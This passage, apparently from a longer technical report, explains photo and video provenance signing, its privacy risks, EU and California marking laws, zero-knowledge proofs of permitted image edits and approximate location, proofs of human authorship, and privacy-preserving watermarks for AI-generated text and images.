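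This protection starts only after Apple develops the picture. Another reader of the blog quoted an Apple support page warning that an undeveloped photo may include the phone's serial number. It also includes the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. A source who sent the newsroom the undeveloped photo, thinking it better evidence, could reveal which phone took it and perhaps expose a colleague standing at the edge of the picture.

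#### Withdrawing photos

Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. It also runs an AI model on the raw data to check for the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor, and keeps the model's workings secret so that forgers can't adapt to it. According to Gregory, the system also keeps a running score, and Apple can revoke a whole series of photos from one camera if the series drifts too far from what a real sensor produces.

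To revoke a sensor's photos, Apple must know which photos came from that sensor. In the text that Schneier quotes, Apple acknowledges that its revocation service keeps a private record of photo identifiers and the associated sensors. The service never receives the pictures. The final check runs on the viewer's own device, which compares the photo with a stored list of revoked ones, so nobody learns which photo the viewer was looking at.

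Reference Image therefore has no issuer unlinkability. Apple can't see the photo of the beating, but if the authorities obtained an order for the record behind a published photo, Apple might be able to identify the sensor. Apple also has factory records that pair sensors with phones, and a phone bought with a bank card and registered to an account would be easy to trace to its buyer. Apple promises that the record isn't public, which is a weaker assurance than having no record.

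In return, Apple can withdraw a compromised camera's earlier photos without exposing its owner, which would be difficult for an issuer of fully anonymous signatures. I think this trade is defensible for most photographers, who fear strangers online more than a court order served on Apple. It is worse for a source whose government can compel Apple.

### What critics say about Apple's design

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the problem of photographed screens as soon as Apple published the design. Before the launch, Buchanan had expected Apple's control over its own hardware to push forgers towards photographing screens.

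Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* explains that Sony tests whether a photo's subject is three-dimensional by using depth information its cameras record with the photo. However, Sony also records the camera's serial number, the detail the prison source most needs to hide.

The other main complaint is that the photographer's anonymity and the viewer's confidence both depend on Apple's cloud working as described. One commenter on Schneier's blog observed that Apple now vouched for images after an upload, instead of photographers vouching for their own. Another worried about revocation, because an authority that wanted a journalist's photos to disappear could press Apple to declare the journalist's phone compromised. The photos would still exist, but viewers would see them as withdrawn.

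A third commenter thought Apple could have built this on C2PA, which other companies' software already reads. Apple offers tools that let other developers' apps show reference images, but only on Apple's operating systems. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), the feature was unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and people in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them.

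### Provenance as a surveillance tool

Apple and Google control both the camera and the certificates, so they could build privacy in. C2PA is an open standard that any company or government can put into its products, and human rights groups worry about how some of them will use it. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* draws on the experience of journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers to examine how provenance systems without safeguards could increase surveillance.

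C2PA's own study of possible harms, quoted by the World Privacy Forum reviewers, describes a country where the government issues a digital certificate to every citizen. If the law also required journalists to attach their identity to whatever they post, and camera apps demanded the certificate before signing, the government could use the records to persecute journalists. In another case, an app follows the standard correctly but sells its users' information to other companies.

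An expert who tested C2PA on an election observation mission warned in a published account that the metadata could identify a particular smartphone and its owner. Apps may add such details automatically.

People may also lose the choice to opt out. If platforms and readers come to treat files without a manifest as suspect, a photographer who leaves one out for safety will find it harder to be believed. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether readers should distrust media without credentials, though it tells them not to judge a file on missing credentials alone.

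C2PA relies mainly on consent and redaction to protect creators' privacy. Its guidance says apps should get the creator's clear agreement before collecting provenance data, and should let creators decide whether to include details such as location. The identity assertion is optional. But C2PA can't force companies to follow this guidance, and a government that writes its own rules can ignore it.

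Redaction lets someone remove an assertion after signing. In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights defender films police violence and sends the footage to an organisation, which removes the information about the defender and keeps a record that viewers can still verify. The new manifest shows that an assertion was redacted and usually what kind it was. The list of edits and some other assertions have to stay because viewers need them to understand the file's history.

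This works well for a location or a name, but not for the certificate. The signature on the original claim isn't an assertion, so the organisation can't redact it and keep the original record verifiable. If the defender's phone signs everything with one certificate, the police could still match the footage to the defender's other files. One-use certificates would prevent this, unless the police could get the issuer's records.

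### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input are exempt. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial.

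The EU AI Act's marking rule doesn't require the mark to name the user, the model or the provider. A mark that means only "AI made this" would satisfy its wording. The rule doesn't mention personal data, but the Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so a provider would need a lawful reason to put a user's identity in the mark.

A voluntary code of practice, completed in June 2026, is meant to help providers comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique was reliable enough.

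California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems produce, but not in text. They must also offer a free detection tool. The disclosure must include the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. A developer covered by the act therefore can't legally offer an anonymous image generator in California, whatever cryptography it uses.

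The Act protects users more than developers. It separates system provenance data, which can't reasonably be linked to a particular user, from personal provenance data, which includes personal information and any device or service details that could reasonably be linked to one. The detection tool must show system provenance data and must not show personal provenance data. The developer also may not retain personal provenance data from files that people submit to the tool.

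These rules limit what the public can learn from a file, but the developer may still be able to identify the user. The unique identifier could look random to everyone else but match an entry in the developer's logs that records which account requested the image. Google or Apple may likewise be able to identify a Pixel or iPhone photographer who is anonymous to viewers.

A 2025 amendment extends the Act to cameras first produced for sale in California from 2028. Manufacturers will have to offer a hidden disclosure, on by default, that contains the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The amendment doesn't require a serial number, so a manufacturer could comply with one-use certificates or with a shared signature like Apple's.

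## Proving facts about edits and metadata without showing the original

Before publishing the prison photo, the newsroom would probably crop it, shrink it for its website and black out the face of a prisoner who might suffer reprisals. Each edit invalidates the camera's signature, which covers a hash of the exact original. If the newsroom published the original too, readers could check the signature, but they would also see the prisoner's face.

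Under C2PA, readers have to trust the editing program and hope that nobody has stolen its signing key. Open-source editors usually have no way to protect such a key. With a zero-knowledge proof, readers would need to trust only the camera.

### The statement behind a permitted edit

Datta, Chen and Boneh, in *VerITAS*, designed a system in which the newsroom publishes the edited picture x with a proof of this statement:

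I know an original photo w and a signature σ such that σ is valid for w under the public key vk, and applying the edit f to w gives x.

Readers see x, f and vk, while w and σ stay with the newsroom. The reader's browser checks the proof and confirms that f is on a list of permitted edits. Datta and colleagues suggest the Associated Press's list, which includes cropping and conversion to grey. An earlier talk by Datta and Boneh, *Using Zero-Knowledge Proofs to Fight Disinformation*, included a third condition, that the edited picture keeps the original's metadata. Without this condition, a newsroom could put a new date on an old photo.

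Proving an edit that only removes parts of a picture takes less computation. A camera could sign a separate hash for each piece of the picture, much as an SD-JWT issuer does for each field, and the newsroom could leave some pieces out. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes signatures of this kind that remain valid after cropping. But nearly every photo on a news site has been resized, and the method can't handle that, because resizing blends neighbouring pixels and no selection of signed pieces produces the smaller picture.

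### Why the hash costs so much

A camera signs a 32-byte hash of the photo. Proving that the signature is valid adds about 45 seconds. It is harder to prove that the hash is that of a secret 90-megabyte file, the size of a 30-megapixel photo. SHA-256, which already took up most of the time in Longfellow's proofs about small documents, is impractical at this size. Poseidon, a hash function designed for use inside proofs, takes less computation, but Datta and colleagues' machine ran out of memory when proving the result of hashing a one-megapixel photo with it.

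They therefore have the camera use a hash made almost entirely of additions and multiplications. Suppose a photo has three pixels with brightness 2, 0 and 2, on a scale from 0 to 3. The hash multiplies them by a public grid of random numbers, here with the rows 5, 7, 3 and 4, 1, 9, and keeps remainders modulo 101:

5×2 + 7×0 + 3×2 = 16

4×2 + 1×0 + 9×2 = 26

The hash is (16, 26). A real grid has 128 rows and a column for every pixel, so checking each row separately would mean 128 sums of 30 million terms. The verifier can merge the rows into one by picking random multipliers, say 2 for the first row and 3 for the second. The merged row is 22, 17, 33, and the merged hash is 2×16 + 3×26 = 110, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 101. The prover now has to show only that 22×2 + 17×0 + 33×2 also leaves 9. It can do this without revealing the pixels, using a relative of the sumcheck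 technique in Longfellow. A prover who claimed the hash (16, 27) would need a remainder of 12 and would fail. With full-sized numbers, a false hash has a negligible chance of passing this check.

With this kind of hash, a forger could replace the real pixels with 62, 68 and 80, which also give (16, 26). Finding such substitutes is easy if the values can be any size, but infeasible at full scale if they must be small. The prover therefore has to show that every value is a possible brightness. In the example, it adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the secret list and sorts everything, which gives 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3. It then proves that the sorted list is a rearrangement of the combined list and runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0 or 1. A list containing 62 would fail because sorting would leave a gap between 3 and 62.

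Real pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the camera hashes each colour separately. Each result is 4,096 bytes, which Poseidon shrinks to 32 bytes for signing. On a test machine, the new hash took 4.2 seconds for a 30-megapixel photo, compared with 1.7 seconds for SHA-256. That seems bearable for a camera, but camera makers would have to adopt the new hash. The newsroom also couldn't use the method on photos that phones have already signed with SHA-256.

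Datta and colleagues offer a different version for signers with powerful computers, such as an AI company that signs the images its models generate. The company signs a commitment in a form that the proof system uses, so the newsroom doesn't have to prove anything about a hash. Making the commitment takes about 20 seconds and 19 gigabytes of memory, far more than a camera has.

### Speed and size for photos

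PhotoProof, the first system of this kind, took several minutes in 2016 to produce a proof for an image of 128 by 128 pixels. VerITAS handles 30 megapixels but needs a large server. With 131 gigabytes of memory, it proved the hash in 24 minutes, but each reader's check took over three minutes. A variant doubles or triples the newsroom's proving time to about an hour, at $2.42 of rented computing per photo, and cuts the reader's check of the hash to 0.22 seconds.

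The proof of the edit is separate. Proving that a 33-megapixel photo was cropped to the size *The New York Times* uses online took 2.3 minutes, plus 2.6 minutes of preparation, and a browser could check the proof in two seconds. A photo signed by an AI company needs only the proof of the edit, which costs about nine cents.

VerITAS can also prove that a photo was blurred, but its blur only averages each pixel with its eight neighbours. That is too slight to disguise a face in a photo of this size, so the newsroom should black the face out.

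Later systems run on ordinary computers. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) replaces the memory-intensive steps and compares the new system with three others on a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory: VerITAS, which failed on photos above about four megapixels; VIMz, which proves an edit in small steps and folds them together; and TilesProof-MT, which cuts the photo into tiles. The table shows the results for cropping a 33-megapixel photo to half its size.

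| System | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Proof size | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 6.7 minutes | 63 seconds | 363 MB | 27 GB |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 129 KB | 3 GB |
| VIMz | 112 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB | 9 GB |

A newsroom makes each proof once, but every reader has to download and check it, so VIMz is the best choice for news even though it takes nearly two hours to make a proof. HyperVerITAS's 363-megabyte proof would be far too large for an 8-megabyte picture. One variant of HyperVerITAS has proofs of about 55 kilobytes, but it ran out of memory on large photos. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Digital Image Authenticity*, Atmanavičiūtė of Vilnius University tested VIMz and VerITAS, also found VIMz slow and VerITAS short of memory, and concluded that neither was practical yet.

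Greiner and colleagues also found a privacy leak in VerITAS. To turn a pixel grey, software adds 30% of its red value, 59% of its green and 11% of its blue, then rounds the sum. A pixel with values 120, 80 and 40 gives 87.6, which rounds to 88. VerITAS publishes the rounding error of 0.4 so that the verifier can check the sum. Only about one in a hundred of the colours that round to 88 give exactly 87.6, and Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could use these errors to reconstruct the original closely. Their own system hides each error in a commitment and proves only that it is small.

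### Video

The source's best evidence is a video, which makes the proof harder. Lossy video compression discards detail, so a reader can't recover the exact edited frames from the published file. The proof therefore has to cover the compression as well as the edit.

In *Eva*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues observed that a viewer's software can recover some of the numbers the compressor worked with. Making those numbers public lets the prover skip the most complicated parts of the compression. Video formats process pictures in small blocks, so Eva proves a few blocks at a time and folds each result into a running proof. Proving one minute of 1280-by-720 video at 30 frames a second took about 2.5 hours on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The finished proof is 448 bytes.

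At that rate, a ten-minute video would take about 25 hours. A newsroom might accept this for footage of a killing in custody, though not for daily news. *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposed further ways to reduce the computation, including a way of representing video that makes edits easier to prove.

### What readers still learn, and what they can't check

The basic VerITAS proof reveals vk, the camera's public key. If the source's phone has its own key, vk would link the photo to the source even though the original stays secret. Datta and colleagues suggest publishing a commitment to the key and keeping the key itself in the secret part of the proof, or having cameras use group signatures. The proof would then also have to show that a trusted authority certified the hidden key, as Paquin's anonymous certificates do.

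Permitted edits can still mislead. Datta and colleagues give the example of an editor who crops Alice out of a photo of Alice and Bob, then claims that Bob was alone. In the prison photo, a crop might remove a knife from the prisoner's hand. The reader would know that the newsroom had cropped the picture but not what it had left out, because the proof is designed to hide that. A photo of a screen, or one of Buchanan's forged Pixel photos, would also pass, because the proof starts from whatever the camera signed.

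### Showing roughly where a photo was taken

The newsroom faces a similar choice over metadata. C2PA's redaction can remove the photo's coordinates, which protects the source but leaves readers with no evidence that the photo came from the right country. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposed a middle course in August. The newsroom would carry it out in four steps:

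1. It reads the coordinates from the manifest that the camera signed.
2. It makes a zero-knowledge proof that they lie within, say, 50 kilometres of a named city.
3. It redacts the coordinates, leaving their hash in the signed claim.
4. It attaches the proof in a new manifest.

The standard formula for distance on a globe uses sines and cosines, which are awkward to handle in a proof. Awan and Collomosse replace them with short polynomials that give nearly the same values. In tests on random pairs of points, 99% of the distances were accurate to within 36 metres at the scale of a city and about 1.1 kilometres at the scale of a large country. The proof is 768 bytes and takes 0.64 seconds to make on a high-end laptop and 0.22 seconds to check. The current C2PA standard has no field for such proofs, so the prototype stores them in a custom one.

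Several proofs about one photo can reveal more than any of them alone. If the newsroom proves that the photo was taken within 50 kilometres of each of two cities 90 kilometres apart, the location must be in a strip at most 10 kilometres wide. Awan and Collomosse warn that a service that answers any such question would let an attacker narrow down the location. Even a single proof could reveal it if the photo shows a prison and the circle contains only one.

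#### Catching watermarks moved to another image

If a photo's manifest has been stripped, an invisible watermark can lead back to a stored copy. A forger could copy a genuine photo's watermark onto a fake, and anyone who looked up the fake would then find the genuine photo's history.

To catch this, software can compare the two pictures' fingerprints. A fingerprint is a list of a few hundred numbers that describe what a picture looks like, and it barely changes when someone compresses or slightly crops the picture. If the stored fingerprint were public, a forger could adjust a fake until it matched, so Awan and Collomosse keep it secret. The reader's software sends the fingerprint of the picture on screen, and the service holding the stored one proves that the two are close. A proof for a 512-number fingerprint takes about six seconds.

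One experiment tested four kinds of fingerprint on 1,000 photos, with 2,000 fakes that carried another photo's watermark. A fingerprint designed for detecting copies rejected all 2,000 fakes, while one from a general image classifier rejected only 418. The fakes were unrelated photos, so the experiment didn't cover a forger who replaces one face in the real photo, which would be much harder to catch.

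The proofs also appear not to check that the secret value is the one whose hash is in the signed manifest. The fingerprint proof shows only that the service knows some fingerprint close to the reader's, and the service could always use the reader's own. The written definition of the location proof has the same gap, so a dishonest newsroom could enter the coordinates of the city itself. Awan and Collomosse rely on the hash in the manifest to provide the link, but only a proof that recomputes the hash would enforce it, and without that step readers have to trust whoever made the proof.

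### Evidence that a person wrote a text

Text has no equivalent of a camera sensor. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, March 2026) proposes collecting evidence as a person writes. Software on the writer's computer records typing rhythm, pauses and revisions. Typing patterns can identify a person and may show signs of stress or early Parkinson's disease, so the system keeps this data on the computer and publishes only proofs.

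Every 30 seconds or so, the software makes a proof that:

- it has worked through a long chain of slow calculations, which a faster computer can't do in parallel, so real time must have passed;
- twelve measures of typing behaviour each fall within the normal human range;
- the checkpoints are in order, with a minimum gap between them;
- the changes to the text and the hidden typing data match the published hashes.

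The verifier learns the length of the session and the hash of the text, but not the drafts, the exact times or the writer's identity. The verifier also can't tell that two sessions are by the same writer. Proofs for an hour of writing took 23.4 seconds to make on an Apple laptop, and each takes 8.2 milliseconds to check. They include a SHA-256 calculation, so Awan and Collomosse could probably add one to their location proof without making it too slow.

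The writer controls the computer and may be the one cheating, which is the method's weak point. Condrey found that a forger who knew the rules could pass the basic checks almost every time by inventing typing data within the normal range. Adding tests of how the measures vary together and over time cut the forger's success rate to about 67% per checkpoint. Condrey calculates that the chance of faking a whole hour would then be less than one in a trillion. This assumes the forger can't retry, but someone running the software at home could test invented data against the published limits and replace whatever failed before making the proof. The chain of slow calculations would still take the forger an hour of computer time, but that is cheap.

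Someone who retypes a chatbot's essay presents a different problem, because the typing is human. Condrey looks for revisions, which make up 23% of activity in genuine academic writing and 2% in copying. At the chosen threshold, the test wrongly rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of retypers. The test relies on some editing statistics that the writer has to disclose outside the zero-knowledge proof. A retyper could add false starts on purpose. Condrey also acknowledges that the system can't reliably catch a writer who mixes their own work with pasted AI passages.

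All the attacks in Condrey's evaluation were simulations based on existing typing records, and Condrey proposes a trial with at least 200 writers. People with unusual typing, such as some older or disabled writers, are more likely to fall outside the normal range. If a university required these proofs, it might wrongly accuse these writers of using AI.

### Facts about AI editing

A proof of a permitted edit can show that nobody used AI to add or change anything in a photo after the camera signed it. If the published photo is a crop of the signed original, every remaining pixel has to match. The proof can also show that a picture is AI-generated. If an AI company signs its output, a publisher can prove that its picture is a resized crop of a signed image without showing the rest of that image.

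Neither proof covers what happened before the photo was signed. Phones already use AI to sharpen and brighten photos, and if the phone signs after that step, the proof treats the result as the original. Both proofs require a signed original, so a photographer with an old camera that doesn't sign photos can't use them to show that they avoided AI.

In principle, someone could use a photo's metadata to prove that no AI tool appears in its editing history without revealing that history. Awan and Collomosse's prototype can't do this, because it proves only distances. A proof from metadata would also miss any program that didn't record its work there.

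Proving that someone used AI only in a limited way is much harder. If the newsroom used an AI tool to remove noise from a dark photo and wanted to prove that it did nothing else, the edit f would be the AI model, so the proof would have to cover the model's entire calculation. Even then, a reader would know only which model had processed the photo, and would still have to judge whether the model had added false detail in the shadows.

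## Watermarks that link text and images to a model but not to a user

Condrey's typing software collects evidence that a person wrote a text, while a watermark offers evidence that an AI model generated it. The developer hides a statistical pattern in the model's output, and a detector with the right key can later find it. The pattern can link a text to the model without identifying the user.

### How a text watermark works

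A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words (unrelated to Privacy Pass tokens). At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one it chooses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model that might be equally likely to follow "The weather today was cold and" with "overcast" or "grey". Anthropic's watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words.

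Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text picks each word through a tournament, and a single round works like this:

1. The model draws two candidate words at random, using its normal probabilities.
2. A hash of the key, the preceding words and the candidate makes each candidate green or red, with an equal chance of either.
3. If one candidate is green and the other red, the green one wins. Otherwise the model picks between them at random.

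Suppose the model is equally likely to draw "overcast" or "grey", and the key makes "overcast" green and "grey" red here. The model writes "grey" only if it draws "grey" twice, so it writes "overcast" three times in four. The key may favour "grey" in another sentence, and averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its even chance. If only one word makes sense, both draws produce it and the key has no effect.

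Over many fifty-fifty choices, this procedure ends on a green word five times in eight. Text written without the key would have four in eight. The detector uses the key to work out the colour of every word and counts the green ones. If G of the n words are green, the score is:

(G − n/2) / √(n/4)

This is a special case of a formula in *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025). The table assumes that 60% of the words are green, since some word choices are forced.

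| Words | Green words | Score | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 1 | about 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 60 | 2 | about 1 in 35 |
| 400 | 240 | 4 | about 1 in 27,000 |
| 900 | 540 | 6 | about 1 in a billion |

Quadrupling the text's length doubles the score. The version of SynthID-Text that Duan and colleagues tested uses 30 rounds, each with its own colours, so the detector gets more evidence from each word.

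An older method raises the probability of every green word, which slightly changes what the model tends to write. Developers have mostly preferred methods like SynthID-Text for their products.

The watermark is weak wherever the model has little choice about what to write next. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, which has only one correct ending, and notes that computer code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing. Short passages contain too few choices for reliable detection.

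Rewriting also weakens the watermark. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of two older watermarks on 1,000 answers averaging 360 tokens. After they replaced about a tenth of the words, the detector missed between 2% and 34% of the texts, depending on the version. After a small language model paraphrased the texts, the detector missed between 70% and 95%.

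### What the companies mark and who can check

The EU's marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Anthropic marks text from all Claude models launched since then and is adding the mark to older ones, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The mark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Images and other supported files instead get a C2PA manifest stating that Claude was involved.

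Anyone can check a file with a free tool, but the text detector is in private preview. It is open to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to companies that are legally required to check their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) pointed out in November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still can't test a text.

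Google has marked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024. Google and OpenAI both put SynthID marks in generated images, and people can check for these marks, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). In August, OpenAI was focusing on images and audio, not text, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

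Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could reveal information about a user, their organisation or their chats. If one key marks everybody's text, the anonymity set is everyone who uses Claude. But outsiders can't confirm that everyone's text is marked with the same key while the key is secret. A dishonest developer could mark one suspect's text with a separate key and recognise that person's texts later. Privacy Pass prevents the same trick by making the server prove that it used its published key. A developer that keeps chat records could also search them for a text, whether or not the text is watermarked.

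### Marks that carry a user number

Some researchers have designed watermarks that do identify users. Each user could be given a different key, but the detector would then have to try every key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users, and describes a faster scheme. Its detection time grows only with the number of binary digits in a user number, and 28 digits are enough for 180 million people. If several users combine their texts to hide, the scheme still identifies at least one of them and accuses nobody innocent.

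Duan and colleagues describe another watermark, which hides a 24-bit message split into six groups of four bits. Each word belongs to one group, whose four bits help decide which words are green. The detector tries all 16 possible values for each group and keeps the one that produces the most green words. The message is long enough to give each of 16.7 million users a different number. A reader can't tell whether a text carries such a number, so a prison source who uses a chatbot to translate a statement has to trust the developer's description of the watermark.

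*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) proposes a watermark that reveals less than Anthropic's. Han and Hashimoto report that users see watermarks as surveillance and paraphrase their texts to evade them, which makes the watermarks less useful. Their watermark is too weak to identify a single text as AI-written, but it can show how common AI writing is in a large collection.

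The key makes each complete answer green or red with equal probability. If the model's answer is green, the user gets it. If it is red, the user gets it 37% of the time, and otherwise the model writes another answer and the same rule applies. About 73% of the answers users receive are therefore green, compared with 50% of texts by people. If 569 of 1,000 essays are green, the excess over half is 6.9 percentage points. An entirely AI-written collection would have an excess of 23.1 points, so AI wrote about 30% (6.9/23.1) of the essays.

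A single green essay is poor evidence against a student because half of all human essays are green. At this level of privacy, Han and Hashimoto's estimates were typically off by about 4 percentage points on a standard set of web texts. With only 100 essays and a stronger mark, the typical error was about 11 points. The privacy also weakens if one person is known to have written many of the texts, because the evidence from each text adds up.

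### Secret keys and public keys

If only the developer has the secret key needed to detect a watermark, everyone else has to trust the developer's word. If a court asks whether Claude wrote a defamatory article, Anthropic runs the test even though it has an interest in the answer. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) raises this conflict of interest and also a privacy problem, since someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records has to send the summary to the developer.

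Publishing the key would solve both problems, but anyone could then see which words are green. A forger could add green words to a text the model never wrote, and someone passing off the model's text as their own could replace the green words in it.

Milis and colleagues measured how much this would help attackers. With full access to the detector's workings, attackers could paraphrase nearly every marked text so that the detector missed it. Forgery by paraphrasing, which almost never worked without a detector, succeeded in 6% to 79% of attempts, depending on the watermark. When a public detector answered only yes or no, forgeries succeeded at most about 1% of the time, but removal was somewhat easier than with no detector because attackers could stop as soon as the answer changed.

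They also propose splitting the key. Each word follows either a public key or a private one, chosen at random, so both halves of a genuine text carry a similar signal. A forger who knows only the public key produces a strong public signal and almost no private one, and the developer can detect this by comparing the two. Their strongest forgery method fooled the original detector on almost every text, but this comparison caught most of the forgeries. Anyone can check for the public signal, but only the developer can run the comparison.

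### Hiding a signature in the text

Fairoze and colleagues replace the shared secret with a digital signature. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can run the detector with the public one. The model embeds the signature as it writes:

1. The model writes a short opening passage in the normal way.
2. The developer hashes the passage, signs the hash, and adds extra bits that can correct a few errors. The result is 328 or 360 bits long. A second hash of the passage scrambles these bits so that they look random.
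3. The model writes the next 16 or 32 characters. If their hash matches the next one or two bits of the signature, it keeps them. If not, it tries again.
4. The model repeats step 3 until the text contains the whole signature.

The detector hashes the passages to recover the bits, then checks the signature. The error correction covers places where only one next word is plausible. After "the Tyrannosaurus", for instance, that word is "Rex" whether or not its hash matches.

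Detection takes about a hundredth of a second, and only someone with the private key can sign a new text. But the signature needs 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so most emails and social media posts are too short for it. Changing one word usually destroys the signature, because the hash for each passage also covers the passages before it. Someone could still copy a complete signed section and put other text around it.

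*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) aims for signatures that stay valid after small changes to the text. Milis and colleagues judged in October that no such scheme was yet robust, fast and publicly checkable all at once.

The public key identifies the developer, or at least links all the text its model generates. A developer could avoid this with a group signature, but that would take 336 bytes, about eight times the length of the signature here, and would need at least 8,000 tokens at the same density.

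### Proving a detection without showing the key

The developer can also keep the key secret and prove in zero knowledge that it ran the detector correctly. PVMark, a system by Duan and colleagues, does this in four steps.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its watermark key.
2. When someone disputes a text, the developer uses the key to work out which of its words are green.
3. It publishes the number of green words with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed key and counted correctly.
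4. Anyone can check the proof against the text and calculate the score.

On a server with 256 gigabytes of memory, PVMark took about 30 seconds to prepare and make a proof for a 2,000-token text with a green-word watermark, and 175 seconds for one with SynthID-Text. Checking the proof took less than two seconds. PVMark requires replacing the watermark's usual random-number generator with a hash function that suits zero-knowledge proofs, so it can't prove anything about text that carries the original watermark.

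Nethermind's *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026) reports much faster results for a similar system called zkWM. Making and checking the proofs took 305 to 455 milliseconds in total for texts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens on a desktop computer. The proofs show that the words belong to their claimed green or red lists, that nobody has added or removed words, and that the green share exceeds the detection threshold. The developer can also prove that a text has no mark, which would help if someone falsely claimed that its model wrote the text.

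Readers should accept a commitment to a key only if it is older than the text. In the table above, an unmarked 400-word text reaches a score of 4 by chance once in about 27,000 tries, so a dishonest developer could quickly test that many keys on someone else's text and commit to one that works. For the same reason, readers should be suspicious of a developer that has published many commitments.

Developers also need to limit how many proofs they give. PVMark reveals the number of green words, so a forger who could request proofs freely might change one word at a time and see how the count changes. Milis and colleagues found that detectors that report exact scores help attackers about as much as detectors that show their full workings. zkWM reduces this risk because it proves only that the count is above the threshold.

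These proofs don't make the mark harder to erase, they need the developer's cooperation, and they leave the developer with a copy of the text. *VOW* (2026) keeps the text from the developer by using the masking trick from Privacy Pass. An auditor masks each word and its context, the developer's service applies the key without seeing them, and the auditor removes the mask. A proof shows that the service used its published key. The auditor learns which words are green, so VOW suits an auditor that the developer trusts not to remove or forge marks.

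An either-or proof could, in principle, hide which developer's key detects a watermark. Suppose eight developers publish commitments to their keys. The developer whose key detects the mark could then prove that one of the eight keys detects it, without revealing which one. Readers would learn that the text probably came from a major AI model, without any company having to admit that the text was its own.

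### Hiding a proof in an image

In *ZK-WAGON*, Ramakrishnan, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put a zero-knowledge proof inside an image about the model's calculation that produced it, so the developer can keep the model's weights and the user's prompt private.

1. The developer chooses some of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and writes them as a circuit.
2. When the model generates an image, the software proves that those layers ran correctly.
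3. It compresses the proof and stores it in the last binary digit of the image's colour values. Changing a brightness of 200 to 201 stores one bit, and nobody can see the difference.
4. A viewer's software extracts the proof and checks it with a public key. It also calculates a fingerprint of the picture, to catch any tampering.

Proving only some layers saves a lot of time, but the proof doesn't cover the rest of the calculation, so another model that shared those layers might pass. Ramakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated the method on two small image generators, one of them a modified version of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

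The proof also has to fit in the picture. Duan and colleagues' proofs, which use the same proof system, Halo2, are 14 kilobytes. Embedding a proof of that size would use about a seventh of the colour values in a 512-by-512-pixel image.

The main weakness is that the proof is hidden in the last digits of the colour values. Ordinary JPEG compression and resizing both change these digits, so the proof would probably not survive an upload to social media. An editor could also remove it by randomising those digits, with no visible effect.

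### Claiming an image through its random seed

A creator may want to stay anonymous now but prove later that they made an image. Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A number called the seed determines the noise. In *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tie the seed to the creator.

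1. The creator registers a unique identifier.
2. To make an image, the creator hashes the identifier with the prompt, the model settings and a random number. The hash becomes the seed.
3. If someone else claims the image, the creator gives these inputs to an adjudicator, who recalculates the seed, generates the image again and compares it with the disputed one.
4. The adjudicator estimates how likely a random attempt would be to match the disputed image as closely.

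In tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion, that likelihood could be as low as one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, even after JPEG compression, added noise or changes of shape. A forger who tried a million identifiers and random numbers would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Nobody can generate 2⁵⁰ images to measure such small odds, so Lee and colleagues estimate them by assuming that similarity scores follow a certain type of distribution. The figure depends on that assumption, which their tests support.

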